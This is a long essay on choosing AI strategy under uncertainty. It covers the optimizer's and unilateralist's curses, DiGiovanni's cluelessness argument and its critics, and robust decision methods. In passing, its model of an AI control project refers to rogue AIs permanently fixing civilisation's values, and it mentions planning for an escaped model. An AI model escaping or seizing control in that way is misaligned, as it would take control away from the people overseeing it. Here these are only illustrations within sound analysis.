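|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment is very hard | 10–60% | Race better by 2.1 points | Moratorium better by 2.4 points | 33% |
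| Chance that the campaign succeeds | 5–50% | Race better by 3.8 points | Moratorium better by 6.8 points | 21% |

Over these ranges, the campaign's chance of success, which Martin and colleagues left out of their table, matters more than the difficulty of alignment. She should find out what governments would agree to before she commissions another study of alignment. She doesn't need to know more about an input for this decision if no value in its range would reverse the ranking.

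Varying one input at a time can mislead when inputs tend to change together. For example, convincing evidence that alignment is very hard would probably also make governments more willing to stop. Raising to 60% the chance that alignment is very hard favours the moratorium by 2.4 points, and raising to 40% the chance that governments stop favours it by 4.4 points. Raising both favours it by 9.8 points, more than the two effects added together.

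An analyst who can't defend single figures can use ranges that include harm, or test each policy across many possible futures.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that if we score many strategies with a model and pick the one with the highest score, we should expect it to do worse than the model estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. The top strategy usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because errors raised its estimate.

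The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their simplest example. Three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With ten options the highest estimate averages about 1.5, and with a hundred about 2.5. Comparing more strategies therefore makes the highest score less trustworthy.

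The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are far apart, because errors are then less likely to determine which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler issued a correction in 2007 because a simulation error had made their figures for this effect wrong, but the pattern held.

Their remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what we would have expected of such an option before evaluating it. If the prior and the errors both follow a bell curve, the corrected estimate is:

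prior mean + (estimate − prior mean) × prior spread² / (prior spread² + error spread²)

Suppose the values of some kind of intervention have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in our estimates have a standard deviation of 3. An intervention with an estimated value of 5 then has a corrected value of 5 × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.5, and about a 30% chance of doing harm.

If all the estimates are equally unreliable, the correction lowers the winner's score but doesn't change which option wins. It can change the winner when some estimates are more reliable than others. A second intervention with an estimated value of only 2, but an error spread of 1, has a corrected value of 2 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1, twice that of the first. A speculative plan to change the course of history can therefore rank below a modest project whose effects people have measured.

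### A hundred times better than the median

The curse is relevant to a claim that often motivates strategy research. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* predicts that the best AI interventions will be more than 100 times as effective as the median one, and concludes that finding them is critical. The essay gives no data for this estimate and bases it on the belief, common among effective altruists, that a donation does far more good in some causes than in others.

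Even if the claim is true, the intervention that looks best may be much less effective than the one that is best. If the true effectiveness of a hundred interventions typically differs from the median by a factor of ten in either direction (the base-10 logarithm of effectiveness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1), the best would typically be about 300 times as effective as the median. If our estimates are also typically wrong by a factor of ten, the one that looks best would appear about 3,500 times as effective as the median but would really be about 60 times as effective. The search would still be well worth the effort. But if true effectiveness typically differs by only a factor of three and our estimates are just as inaccurate, the search would find something only about three times as effective as the median.

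The ratio is also meaningful only if the median intervention does good. If many interventions do harm, the median could be close to zero, and an intervention "100 times the median" might have very little value. Muehlhauser's doubts about which goals do more good than harm suggest that this is a real possibility in AI governance.

### When the correction is unreliable

The correction depends on the prior and the size of the errors, both of which may be guesses. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog by a statistician who published a similar paper a year after Smith and Winkler's, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method lets analysts estimate the prior from the options themselves. If the estimates have a variance (spread squared) of 10 and the errors account for 9 of it, the true values have a variance of 1, and the estimate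 of 5 shrinks to 0.5. If the errors account for only 4, the true values have a variance of 6, and the estimate shrinks to 3. Clinical trials can show how large such errors usually are. Nobody has a comparable record for AI strategies, because hardly anyone has learned their true values.

The shape of the prior matters most when an estimate is extreme. Under the bell curve above, an estimate of 15 shrinks to 1.5. If one intervention in a hundred instead comes from a more variable group, whose true values have a spread of 10, an estimate of 5 still shrinks to about 0.5, but an estimate of 15 shrinks only to about 13.6, because such a high figure is now far more likely to come from the unusual group. Two analysts who agree about 99% of interventions could therefore differ ninefold in how they value the most promising one.

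Shrinking the estimates does not remove an error they all share. If every model in a comparison wrongly assumes that a longer American lead makes AI safer, all the strategies that lengthen the lead will score too high. Shrinking also overcorrects if an analyst has already lowered her estimate because similar projects usually disappoint and then lowers it again for the same reason.

### The unilateralist's curse

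A similar error arises when many people consider the same action and any one of them can take it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) points out that the most optimistic person then decides for everyone. If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten people and a 10% chance of error each, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

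Nobody in this model is selfish or reckless. One of the historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting that they "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same, but their restraint made no difference once he had acted. Similarly, the small research group ACS decided in 2023 not to publish its ideas for making language models better agents, but this helped only as long as everyone else with the same ideas also withheld them.

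Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. One is for people to share and discuss their evidence, although they may still disagree afterwards, and when the information is dangerous, the dispute may be about whether to share it.

They can also choose to act only when their own estimate is well above zero, because it may be the highest in the group. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both have a spread of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

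Finally, they can leave the decision to a group or an institution while keeping their own opinions, a policy Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on safety rules. A majority vote works very well if people's errors are independent. In the ten-person example, the chance that six or more wrongly favour the act is about 1 in 7,000. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken report, the vote is no safer than one person's judgement.

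A funder can also learn from other people's decisions. Suppose a grant is equally likely to do good or harm, and each of three funders judges such grants correctly 90% of the time. If one of them judges the grant good, her odds are 9 to 1 in favour. If she then learns that the other two independently judged it harmful, the odds become 9 × 1/9 × 1/9, or 1 to 9, and she should put the chance that it does good at 10%. If she knows only that they declined to fund it, she should first find out why, because a refusal for lack of money is no evidence about the grant.

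The main objection is that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were often so deferential that a bias towards acting alone brought them closer to the right amount of it. The second answer suggests that we should check in each case whether other pressures already hold people back. Competition and investors push AI companies to release models, so the curse probably does more harm there than it did among officials who faced prison for leaking.

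### When anyone can block a good act

The opposite failure occurs when an action needs everyone's consent. If ten governments must all ratify a beneficial treaty, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. The remedies are the same, except that a government tempted to refuse should consider that it may be the most pessimistic of the ten.

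AI developers face both problems. Any one of them can irreversibly publish a powerful model's weights, the numbers that let others run it, or ruin a voluntary pause by continuing to train. The usual advice to hold back when in doubt helps with the first problem, but it worsens the second if developers who doubt the pause refuse to join it.

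## The argument that no strategy can be shown to be better

Corrections for the optimizer's curse deal with errors whose typical size we can at least guess. A consideration nobody has thought of yet is harder to correct for, because it could change the sign of an estimate as well as its size. Some writers believe the long-run future holds so many such considerations that nobody can justify ranking one strategy above another by its total consequences.

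### Considerations that reverse the advice

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an idea or fact a crucial consideration if noticing it reverses or greatly changes a conclusion about what to do. A second one can then reverse the conclusion again. For example, technological progress has made people healthier and richer, so we should speed it up. But faster progress now may mainly mean faster progress in AI, which leaves less time to make AI safe, so we should slow it down. Yet if humanity is in danger every year until better technology protects it, going slowly means more years of danger, so we should speed up after all.

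Each step is a reasonable argument, and a person's advice depends on where she happens to stop. DiGiovanni infers from cases like this that we will probably find more reversals. For example, early warnings about AI may have encouraged people to found the companies that are now racing to build it. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill describe a similar problem for people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. Such people might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and never thought of trying to start the scientific revolution sooner.

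Today's advice can still have some value despite a history of reversals. Suppose three considerations remain undiscovered, and each independently has a 30% chance of reversing the advice. The advice will turn out right if none of them reverses it or exactly two do, which has about a 53% chance of happening. If the possible benefit and harm are equally large, the action still has about 6% of its apparent value. If each consideration instead had a 70% chance of reversing the advice, it would have a 47% chance of being right, and we should do the opposite. Someone who can't say whether 30% or 70% is the better figure doesn't know whether to follow the advice or do the opposite.

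### Simple and complex cluelessness

In a 2016 paper, Greaves distinguished two ways of not knowing an action's long-run effects, one of which she calls simple cluelessness. Suppose you stop to give a stranger directions and delay him by a minute. That may change when he and his partner conceive a child, and so which child they have. After a few centuries the world could contain entirely different people, including a tyrant who would otherwise never have lived. But walking past the stranger could just as easily have led to a tyrant. You have no reason to expect either choice to have better effects of this kind, so you can ignore them.

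In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that one option's unforeseen effects would tend to be much better than the other's, some reasons to think that they would tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Chip controls, for example, might give American developers time for safety work, or they might destroy the trust that an international pause would need. Unlike the delay to the stranger, chip controls involve specific mechanisms that favour different answers, so we can't assume that their good and bad effects balance. A small extra benefit, such as saving a few dollars, wouldn't settle the choice either, although it would if the options were exactly balanced.

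### DiGiovanni's three premises

Anthony DiGiovanni thinks much of this difficulty comes from unawareness, which means not having thought of some possibilities, or understanding them only vaguely. "AI takes over," for example, covers an enormous range of futures that we can't list, let alone say how good or bad each would be. He developed the argument in a series of essays in 2025 and restated it in June 2026. It concerns impartial altruism, which here means judging actions by all their consequences for everyone, everywhere and at any time.

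His normative premise sets a standard for ranking actions on those grounds. To rank funding a safety laboratory above funding a chip register, an analyst needs a reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, with the same evidence but able to think through every possible consequence, would give the laboratory a higher expected value. It isn't enough that the laboratory seems better to her. She doesn't have to know what her idealised self would conclude, or calculate anything exactly, but she has to be able to explain why she expects that self to favour the laboratory.

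The conceptual premise is that if our understanding of two actions' consequences is vague enough, we have no grounds for expecting the idealised self to rate one above the other, or to rate them equally. DiGiovanni rejects exact expected values in such cases because the evidence doesn't favour one figure over many others. He also rejects the weaker policy of always following a best guess. If we don't know how to weigh the reasons on each side, he argues, a hunch is one more reason to weigh and can't settle which action is better. His formal version uses an imprecise credence, which is a set of probability functions, and counts one action as better only if it comes out better under every function in the set.

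The empirical premise is that our understanding of any two real actions is that vague. DiGiovanni accepts that we can make ordinary choices despite unawareness. We can't list every effect of eating a sandwich, but we know how food works and have eaten many sandwiches safely. We have no comparable knowledge of how superintelligence would develop, what a civilisation spread across space would value, or how it might deal with others. Nor do we have a record of successful attempts to improve the whole future.

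If all three premises hold, nobody can justify preferring any action over another on the basis of impartial altruism. DiGiovanni's conclusion leaves room for other reasons to act, such as reasons to be honest and compassionate. Someone could therefore have a reason not to deceive regulators even if she has no idea how the deception would affect the year 3000.

Those other reasons may not avoid the problem completely. *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett, 2026) quotes an unnamed judge of a later essay contest, who pointed out that any plausible morality has to count consequences sometimes. If all else is equal, for instance, you should save two drowning children rather than one. Anyone whose moral view counts those lives has to explain why it can leave out whatever the children's descendants will do.

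### A model of an AI safety project

DiGiovanni illustrates the empirical premise with a researcher who is deciding whether to work on AI control, meaning methods for using an AI system safely even if it has goals its developers didn't intend. The example uses a model with four kinds of long-run future. In three of them, rogue AIs, benevolent humans or malevolent humans permanently fix civilisation's values before it spreads through space. The fourth covers everything else, including a war that prevents anyone on Earth from settling space.

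The project changes the probability of each kind of future. The four probabilities always total 100%, so the changes add up to zero. The value of the project is the sum of each change multiplied by the value of that future. The table uses one set of figures from the ranges DiGiovanni considers plausible, with value in arbitrary units.

| Kind of future | Change in probability | Value | Contribution |
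|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AIs fix their values | −2.0 points | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans fix their values | +1.0 point | 2.0 | +0.0200 |
| Malevolent humans fix their values | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 |

The project looks worthwhile, but with the other figures unchanged, the total is positive only if the value of a future shaped by benevolent humans is above 1.42. DiGiovanni's range for that value runs from 0.2 to 2.0. At 0.2, that future contributes +0.0020 and the total is −0.0122.

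The reversal also depends on giving the rogue AIs' future a fairly high value. If that future were worth nothing, the project's total would still be +0.0018 with the benevolent future at 0.2. Many people will find it absurd to value a future run by rogue AIs above one run by benevolent humans. DiGiovanni allows for it because he doubts we know whether humans would reflect more carefully than AIs before fixing their values permanently, or cooperate better with other civilisations. Ruling this out would narrow the ranges, but not always enough to settle whether the total is positive. If both futures were worth 0.7, the total would still be −0.0072, because only half of the probability taken from the rogue AIs goes to benevolent humans.

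Averaging over the range gives a positive or negative result depending on how likely each value is taken to be. If every value from 0.2 to 2.0 is equally likely, the benevolent future is worth 1.1 on average and the project's expected value is −0.0032. If higher values seem more likely and the average is 1.5, the project's expected value is +0.0008. DiGiovanni objects that nothing we know favours one of these weightings over the other. We can't collect data to settle the question, as an analyst could if a model of chip sales showed such a reversal, because the civilisations involved don't exist.

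The figures are guesses, as DiGiovanni says, so the model can't show that AI control is useless or harmful. But when an analyst counts all the consequences, small changes in the assumptions can switch the estimated overall effect between positive and negative.

### Hitting a target that is good to hit

DiGiovanni considers an action better than doing nothing only if its target is good to hit, which he calls outcome robustness, and the action hits that target, which he calls implementation robustness. In the table, the project hits its target by making a rogue AI future two percentage points less likely. The fall in the value of the benevolent future from 2.0 to 0.2 casts doubt on whether that target was good to hit.

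Other figures in the model give reason to doubt the action itself. Research on control might make companies complacent, speed up the development of more capable systems, or draw people away from better safety projects. In one comparison, the project is worth +0.0005 if it lowers the chance of a rogue AI future by half a percentage point, and −0.0045 if it raises that chance by the same amount and lowers the chance of the "anything else" futures to match.

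The project's value also depends on which future becomes more likely instead. In another comparison, the project lowers the chance of a rogue AI future by 0.2 points. If all of that probability shifts to the benevolent humans future, the project is worth +0.0010. If only a fifth does and the rest shifts to "anything else", which has a slightly negative value here, the project is worth −0.0003.

Someone who mainly wants people now alive to survive doesn't need most of these values. She doesn't have to compare a galaxy run by rogue AIs with one run by humans, because she counts any future in which AI kills everyone as a disaster. She still has to judge whether control research would make that disaster less likely, and whether it would make a deadly war more likely. Those questions are hard, but they concern the next few decades and mechanisms that people can study. DiGiovanni's argument is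 therefore strongest against cases for an AI strategy that rest on the value of the distant future.

### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

MacAskill accepts that any action could do enormous harm by changing who is born over thousands of years, but thinks the chance of doing even more good than expected cancels this out, leaving the effects we can estimate. His reply works for simple cluelessness, the case he was discussing. Nate Soares reasons similarly about surprises that nobody has imagined. If he has no reason to think they would make an event more or less likely, he leaves his credence unchanged.

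DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they cancel out. If we discover a new way for a policy to backfire, we learn something about what else we may have missed, so we can no longer treat the remaining unknowns as symmetric. Robi Rahman, a reader, called this good news, because we can use evidence about the direction of our errors to correct them. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions, so the overall correction is unclear.

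If nearly all of a policy's surprises had been bad, Rahman would be right about it, since we should then expect more bad ones. But the surprises people notice may not be representative of those that exist. Researchers tend to find the possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss, and a community that enjoys clever objections will find more ways for a plan to fail than to succeed. Correcting for these habits takes more judgement, which people also disagree about.

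### Can we trust our intuitions?

An intuition needs to be right only slightly more often than chance to be useful. If someone's sense of which strategy is better had a 51% chance of being right, and the possible benefit and harm were equal, the expected gain from following it would be 2% of the full benefit. Gregory Lewis thinks we can expect our intuitions to be at least this accurate. Good forecasters do much better than chance on hard geopolitical questions without working through every path events might take, and he sees judging which actions tend to do good as a similar task.

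DiGiovanni answers that geopolitical questions, such as how long a war will last, involve social forces that people have seen at work many times, while the value of the whole future may depend on mechanisms unlike any we know. He adds that nobody has ever checked an intuition about total consequences against the truth. The 2022 forecasting tournament partly supports him, since accuracy on its short-run questions did not correlate with views about long-run risk. A good record on elections and wars is therefore weak evidence that intuitions about strategy are better than chance, though none of this shows that they aren't.

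Richard Ngo objects that DiGiovanni's reasoning would also undermine everyday decisions. People who choose a career or start a company can't model the consequences exactly and are unaware of many things that will matter, but we don't call them clueless. DiGiovanni replies that the two cases differ in degree. A comparison fails when its result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and he thinks this happens with judgements about the whole future but not with most everyday ones.

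The test is sensible, but it doesn't draw a clear boundary, because people can disagree about which choices are arbitrary. Many questions in AI strategy, such as whether the Match Act would prevent a catastrophe by 2050, fall somewhere between the examples of the sandwich and the fate of the universe.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that credences may be imprecise but deny that the imprecision is severe enough to matter here. They think that under every probability function in any reasonable set, work to reduce AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. If so, the work comes out ahead under every function in the set and meets even DiGiovanni's strict rule. DiGiovanni replies that they greatly understate the chance that such work backfires.

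The history of the field supports DiGiovanni on this point, at least for AI policy. The specialists Muehlhauser consulted disagreed about whether the expected result was positive or negative, and when informed people disagree about that, it is hard to insist that every reasonable probability function makes it positive. A chance of harm alone would not support this conclusion, since it is compatible with a good expected result.

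### Do we have to rank our options anyway?

Several critics argue that we can't avoid ranking strategies, because doing nothing is also a choice. Soares imagines being forced at gunpoint to name the minute when something will happen. Nobody could justify such a precise answer, but you would name the best minute you could. DiGiovanni accepts that we always have to do something, but denies that this gives us an impartial reason to do one thing rather than another. He seems right, since having to choose between two unmarked roads gives a traveller no evidence about which is shorter.

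Lewis and Carl Shulman defend precise numbers on more practical grounds, arguing that people who use them make better decisions. DiGiovanni thinks this argument is circular. To say that a method does better on average, we have to decide how much each kind of decision counts towards the average, and he says we lack the precise weights to do that. Elga's worry about refusing two bets that together guarantee a profit is a separate objection. DiGiovanni rejects the assumptions about sequences of choices that such arguments rely on.

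*The Learning Trap* (2026) tries to test the practical claim by simulating a precise Bayesian agent alongside imprecise ones. In one of its models, agents explore unfamiliar options for a while and then use what they have learned. DiGiovanni grants that exploring would help given enough time, but replies that we don't know how much time we have or whether exploring would do damage. More generally, a method that works in a simulation may not work in our world, because the programmer chose the simulation's rules and our world's rules may be different.

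Chappell and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen make the most intuitive objection, that some acts are obviously better for the world than others, so we should reject a premise of any argument that implies they aren't. DiGiovanni answers that we can't directly see which act has better total consequences, as we can see which of two towers is taller. We can be certain that murder is wrong because it violates someone's rights and causes terrible suffering, without having any view about its effects on the next billion years.

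One critic's change of mind about a shrimp welfare charity illustrates his point. He had described donations to it as robustly good in expectation, but within months he no longer knew whether stunning farmed shrimps before slaughter raised or lowered total welfare, because it might affect the vast numbers of tiny animals in the soil. He remained certain that donating was better than killing his family. That certainty is reasonable, but it seems unlikely to rest on an estimate of the effects on soil animals.

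Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, considers a more pragmatic response. If DiGiovanni is right, no action is better than any other, so we lose nothing by acting as if he is wrong. But Crisford acknowledges that people have other reasons for acting. If impartial reasons don't favor any action, we should decide on the basis of honesty, loyalty or concern for people now alive. These reasons might favor something quite different from an AI strategy chosen for its effects on the distant future.

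### What the 2026 critics added

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a week of debate and an essay contest on the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the contest drew 76 essays. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, whose ideas DiGiovanni had drawn on. They gave prizes to three essays but withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000, and said that no entry had significantly changed their minds. Since one judge had written the argument and another had contributed to it, the judges' response is weak evidence that the argument is sound. Their comments do show more precisely where people disagree.

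In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Elliott Thornley (2026) imagines a claim so obscure that your set of probabilities for it includes values below 1% and above 99%. You can take a gamble that saves 100 people if the claim is true, take one that saves 100 if it is false, or save one person for certain. Under DiGiovanni's rule, neither gamble is better than saving one person, because each does worse under some probability in the set. But you could flip a fair coin to decide which gamble to take. That would save 50 people on average however likely the claim is, so it is better than saving one person under every probability in the set.

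So even if all three premises are true, some actions can be better than others. Thornley suggests choosing an action that is uniquely best under at least one probability function in the set. In practice, this means picking some reasonable probabilities and maximising expected value, much as people did before they heard DiGiovanni's argument.

Thornley's rule gives little help with the main disputes about AI. Clifton points out that continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one reasonable set of probabilities, while another set makes it terrible and favours leaving to campaign for a pause. The rule could permit both, although they work against each other. It is also hard to tell which actions the rule excludes. Thornley had proposed checking whether an action could plausibly be better than slight variations on it, such as giving a charity a cent more or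 less, but conceded in the comments that this test doesn't work.

Magnus Vinding shared second prize for arguing against the rule that one action must do better than the alternatives under every probability function. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), he objects that an action fails this test if it falls short under a single function, even if it does far better under all the others. He proposes treating justification as a matter of degree.

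In an example from JohannWolfgang's *A note against the maximality rule* (2026), someone's credence that a pause in AI development would lower existential risk runs from 45% to 65%. If the pause would gain or lose 100 units, its expected value runs from −10 to +30, so under the strict rule she can't rank it against doing nothing. One of Vinding's measures divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Here that gives 10/20, or 0.5, a moderate degree of support for the pause. Under the strict rule, new evidence that raised the bottom of the range from 45% to 49.9% would make no difference, but the pause would rank as definitely better once the bottom passed 50%.

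DiGiovanni replied that the ends of the range are vague. If the bottom could just as well be 35%, the expected value would run from −30 to +30 and the support would disappear. Clifton added that adding the same background consequence to both options can reverse a comparison of their midpoints, even though the difference between the options is unchanged. Vinding answered that a graded approach would still leave far fewer cases undecided than the strict rule. He is probably right, but the graded approach helps with the pause only if people can give some reason for putting the bottom of the range at 45% rather than 35%.

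The other second-prize essay, written under the name Impartial Partially, defends a version of bracketing, which means basing a decision on the consequences we aren't clueless about. In this version, we first ask how the decision would affect each person and set aside everyone for whom we can't tell. DiGiovanni said the essay had moved him towards this version, but he doubted that it would guide action. An intervention may be clearly good for some people in the far future and clearly bad for others, so we would still have to weigh one group against the other.

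West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats the problem as a shortage of thinking time. A person may know all the relevant facts without having worked out what they imply. West argues that we can then estimate how much we are missing and keep thinking until the chance of a serious oversight is low enough. This approach suits questions such as whether a proposed law has a loophole, but it helps less when the missing consideration depends on facts that nobody has yet, such as how a superintelligence would behave.

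### Which premise carries the most weight

People who reject DiGiovanni's conclusion still have to decide what is wrong with the argument, because different answers support different strategies. Someone who rejects the normative premise in favour of bracketing should probably put more effort into present harms. Someone who believes in best guesses has to include strange and distant considerations in her guess, even when they are hard to estimate. A third person might accept both premises but think a few cautious steps, such as saving money until we know more, are clear enough to rank. She should prefer those steps to popular projects that depend on arbitrary estimates.

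DiGiovanni expects the most useful new criticism to concern the normative premise and his case against best guesses, because philosophers have explored them least. But the empirical premise matters most for choosing an AI strategy. The other two only describe what would follow if our understanding were vague enough, so someone can accept both and still rank two strategies if the plausible ranges for their effects are narrow. The empirical premise rules that out for every pair of actions anyone actually faces, which is a very broad claim to base on a few mechanisms and a list of past reversals. DiGiovanni himself told a reader that we are only "probably" clueless about every pair, and that much better evidence and theories could change this for some.

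We could test the premise by starting with an easy choice and gradually making it more realistic. Almost everyone would agree that pressing a button certain to kill all of humanity is worse than not pressing it, and anyone who disagrees could substitute another outcome they are sure is bad. Stopping a group that is trying to cause a deadly pandemic is slightly less clearly good, since a failed attack might teach humanity to protect itself. Persuading a government to take pandemics more seriously is even less clearly good. At each step, informed people could try to make the best case that the action does harm. If they couldn't make a good case for some choice that people really face, the premise would be false as stated.

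Research could also show whether forecasts stay accurate when new considerations are discovered. DiGiovanni suggests comparing forecasting methods across fields where such discoveries have been rare and fields where they have been common. If some methods stayed accurate even where discoveries were common, we would have more reason to trust them on AI. His premise would gain support if accuracy fell sharply as discoveries became more common.

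Muehlhauser reversed his position on chip subsidies within a year, which is slight evidence for the premise. If analysts spent the next decade looking hard for reasons to reverse their advice on chip controls, safety testing and pauses, and found hardly any, that would be evidence against it.

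## Choosing when the uncertainty remains

A government that must decide on AI rules this year can't wait a decade to learn how often its advisers will reverse their advice. Unless it accepts DiGiovanni's conclusion that nobody can rank the options, it needs a way to choose despite the uncertainty. It could choose the option with the highest expected value, look for one with acceptable results in many possible futures, keep its options open until it knows more, or divide its resources among several strategies.

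### Three strategies and two possible worlds

Suppose a government can do one of three things. It can move fast, which means leaving developers free to build. It can restrict development now. Or it can prepare to intervene, leaving developers mostly free while it learns to detect danger and gains the power to stop them. The results depend on whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard. These payoffs are invented:

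| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Move fast | 100 | −100 |
| Restrict | 40 | 20 |
| Prepare to intervene | 80 | 0 |

If the chance that alignment is easy is *p*, moving fast has an expected value of 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. Restricting is worth 20 + 20*p*, and preparing is worth 80*p*. Moving fast therefore beats preparing only when *p* is above 83%, and restricting beats preparing only when *p* is below 33%. Two officials who put the chance at 40% and 80% disagree a great deal about how likely alignment is to be easy, but preparing has the highest expected value under both estimates.

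The government can also choose without probabilities. An option's regret in a world is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in that world. For example, if alignment is hard, restricting has the best payoff, 20, and moving fast has a payoff of −100, so the regret of moving fast is 20 − (−100) = 120.

| | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
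| Move fast | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Restrict | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Prepare to intervene | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Under minimax regret, the government chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, so it prepares. Under maximin, it chooses the option with the highest worst payoff (from −100, 20 and 0), so it restricts. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers models of the climate and the economy, describes maximin decisions as often too conservative. Here, a government following maximin would give up 40 units in the easy world to gain 20 in the hard one, even if the hard world had only a one-in-a-thousand chance.

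Calculating expected value requires a probability for each world and a payoff for each result, and the payoffs can matter as much as the probabilities. If moving fast in the hard world would lose 1,000 units instead of 100, the chance that alignment is easy would have to be above 98% to justify moving fast. The calculation produces a definite answer even when the figures are poor, so an analyst should report the thresholds as well as the answer.

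### Doing acceptably in many futures

Researchers call uncertainty "deep" when people can list possible futures but can't say how likely each one is. Many who study it recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing an option whose results are good enough in as many futures as possible. This method requires a list of futures and a standard for "good enough".

The choice can depend heavily on that standard. If any payoff of at least zero is acceptable, restricting and preparing pass in both worlds. If the standard is 10, only restricting passes in both. If it is 50, moving fast and preparing pass only in the easy world, and restricting passes in neither.

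The best-known method of this kind is Robust Decision Making, which the American research organisation RAND developed around 2000. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, present it as an alternative to planning around a best estimate of the future. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, explain it through an early study by Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should subsidise energy-saving technology as well as tax carbon. The analysts worked in five steps:

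1. They built a computer model in which many simulated energy users made decisions that affected the economy, and so each other's later decisions.
2. They chose the strategies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, or both.
3. They set a plausible range for each uncertain input and used a search program to find 1,611 combinations that could stand for all the rest.
4. They picked out the five inputs that mattered most, varied them, and calculated each strategy's regret in each future.
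5. They searched the remaining combinations for cases that would upset their conclusions. If they found any, they could revise the strategies and start again.

They found that using both policies could work better than the tax alone if people had different preferences and either the technology improved with scale or people learned about it by adopting it. They also worked out how likely severe climate damage and these economic effects would have to be for the combination to be better. Analysts using this method can therefore still use probabilities, but they do so at the end, when they know which ones matter.

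Revising the strategies after a first round of analysis is often the most useful step. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of a city planning a flood wall, where the first round might suggest a design that nobody had considered.

### What the AI applications have calculated

Recent work on AI uses the principles of this method more than its calculations. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to act early, respond quickly to change and set risk thresholds suited to complex systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, and to name in advance the events that would make them reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

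*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry. Developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file their planned responses to a set of scenarios, and the registry's staff would look for gaps. They might discover, for example, that two organisations were each relying on the other to shut down an escaped model.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) came closest to a calculation in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They sought eight varied scenarios for each of four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They then rated whether particular government abilities would help in each scenario, and compared five rules for setting priorities.

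Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If this result is right, a government could start both before deciding how much risk it will accept. But when the researchers counted only abilities that would decisively end a crisis, mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model's deployment. The researchers rated only 13 of 65 abilities, once or twice each, and they consider the ranking tentative.

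Their figures summarise the researchers' judgements, whereas Robalino and Lempert simulated what each policy would do. Climate researchers still have a large advantage, because they can test policies against many published models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) drew 100 model structures from the literature, derived candidate policies from them, and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all 100. AI strategists have no comparable set of models, and *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* calls the existing AI scenarios "much more illustrative than comprehensive".

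### Why settle for good enough?

Mogensen and Thorstad defend looking for an option that is acceptable in many futures, instead of one that is best in many, by comparing futures to voters in an election. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a policy that combines a carbon tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer the tax alone. If the ballot includes two versions of the combined policy and its supporters split evenly, the tax alone wins with 40% against 30% and 30%. Letting people vote for every policy they find acceptable avoids this. Likewise, a strategy shouldn't lose merely because an analyst has listed two versions of it.

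Minimizing the largest regret has a similar weakness. Suppose the government in the first example considers a fourth option, taking over all AI development, with a payoff of −50 if alignment is easy and 100 if it is hard. The best payoff in the hard world is now 100, so the largest regret rises to 100 for preparing but only to 80 for restricting. The government rejects the takeover, whose largest regret is 150, but adding that option has changed its choice from preparing to restricting.

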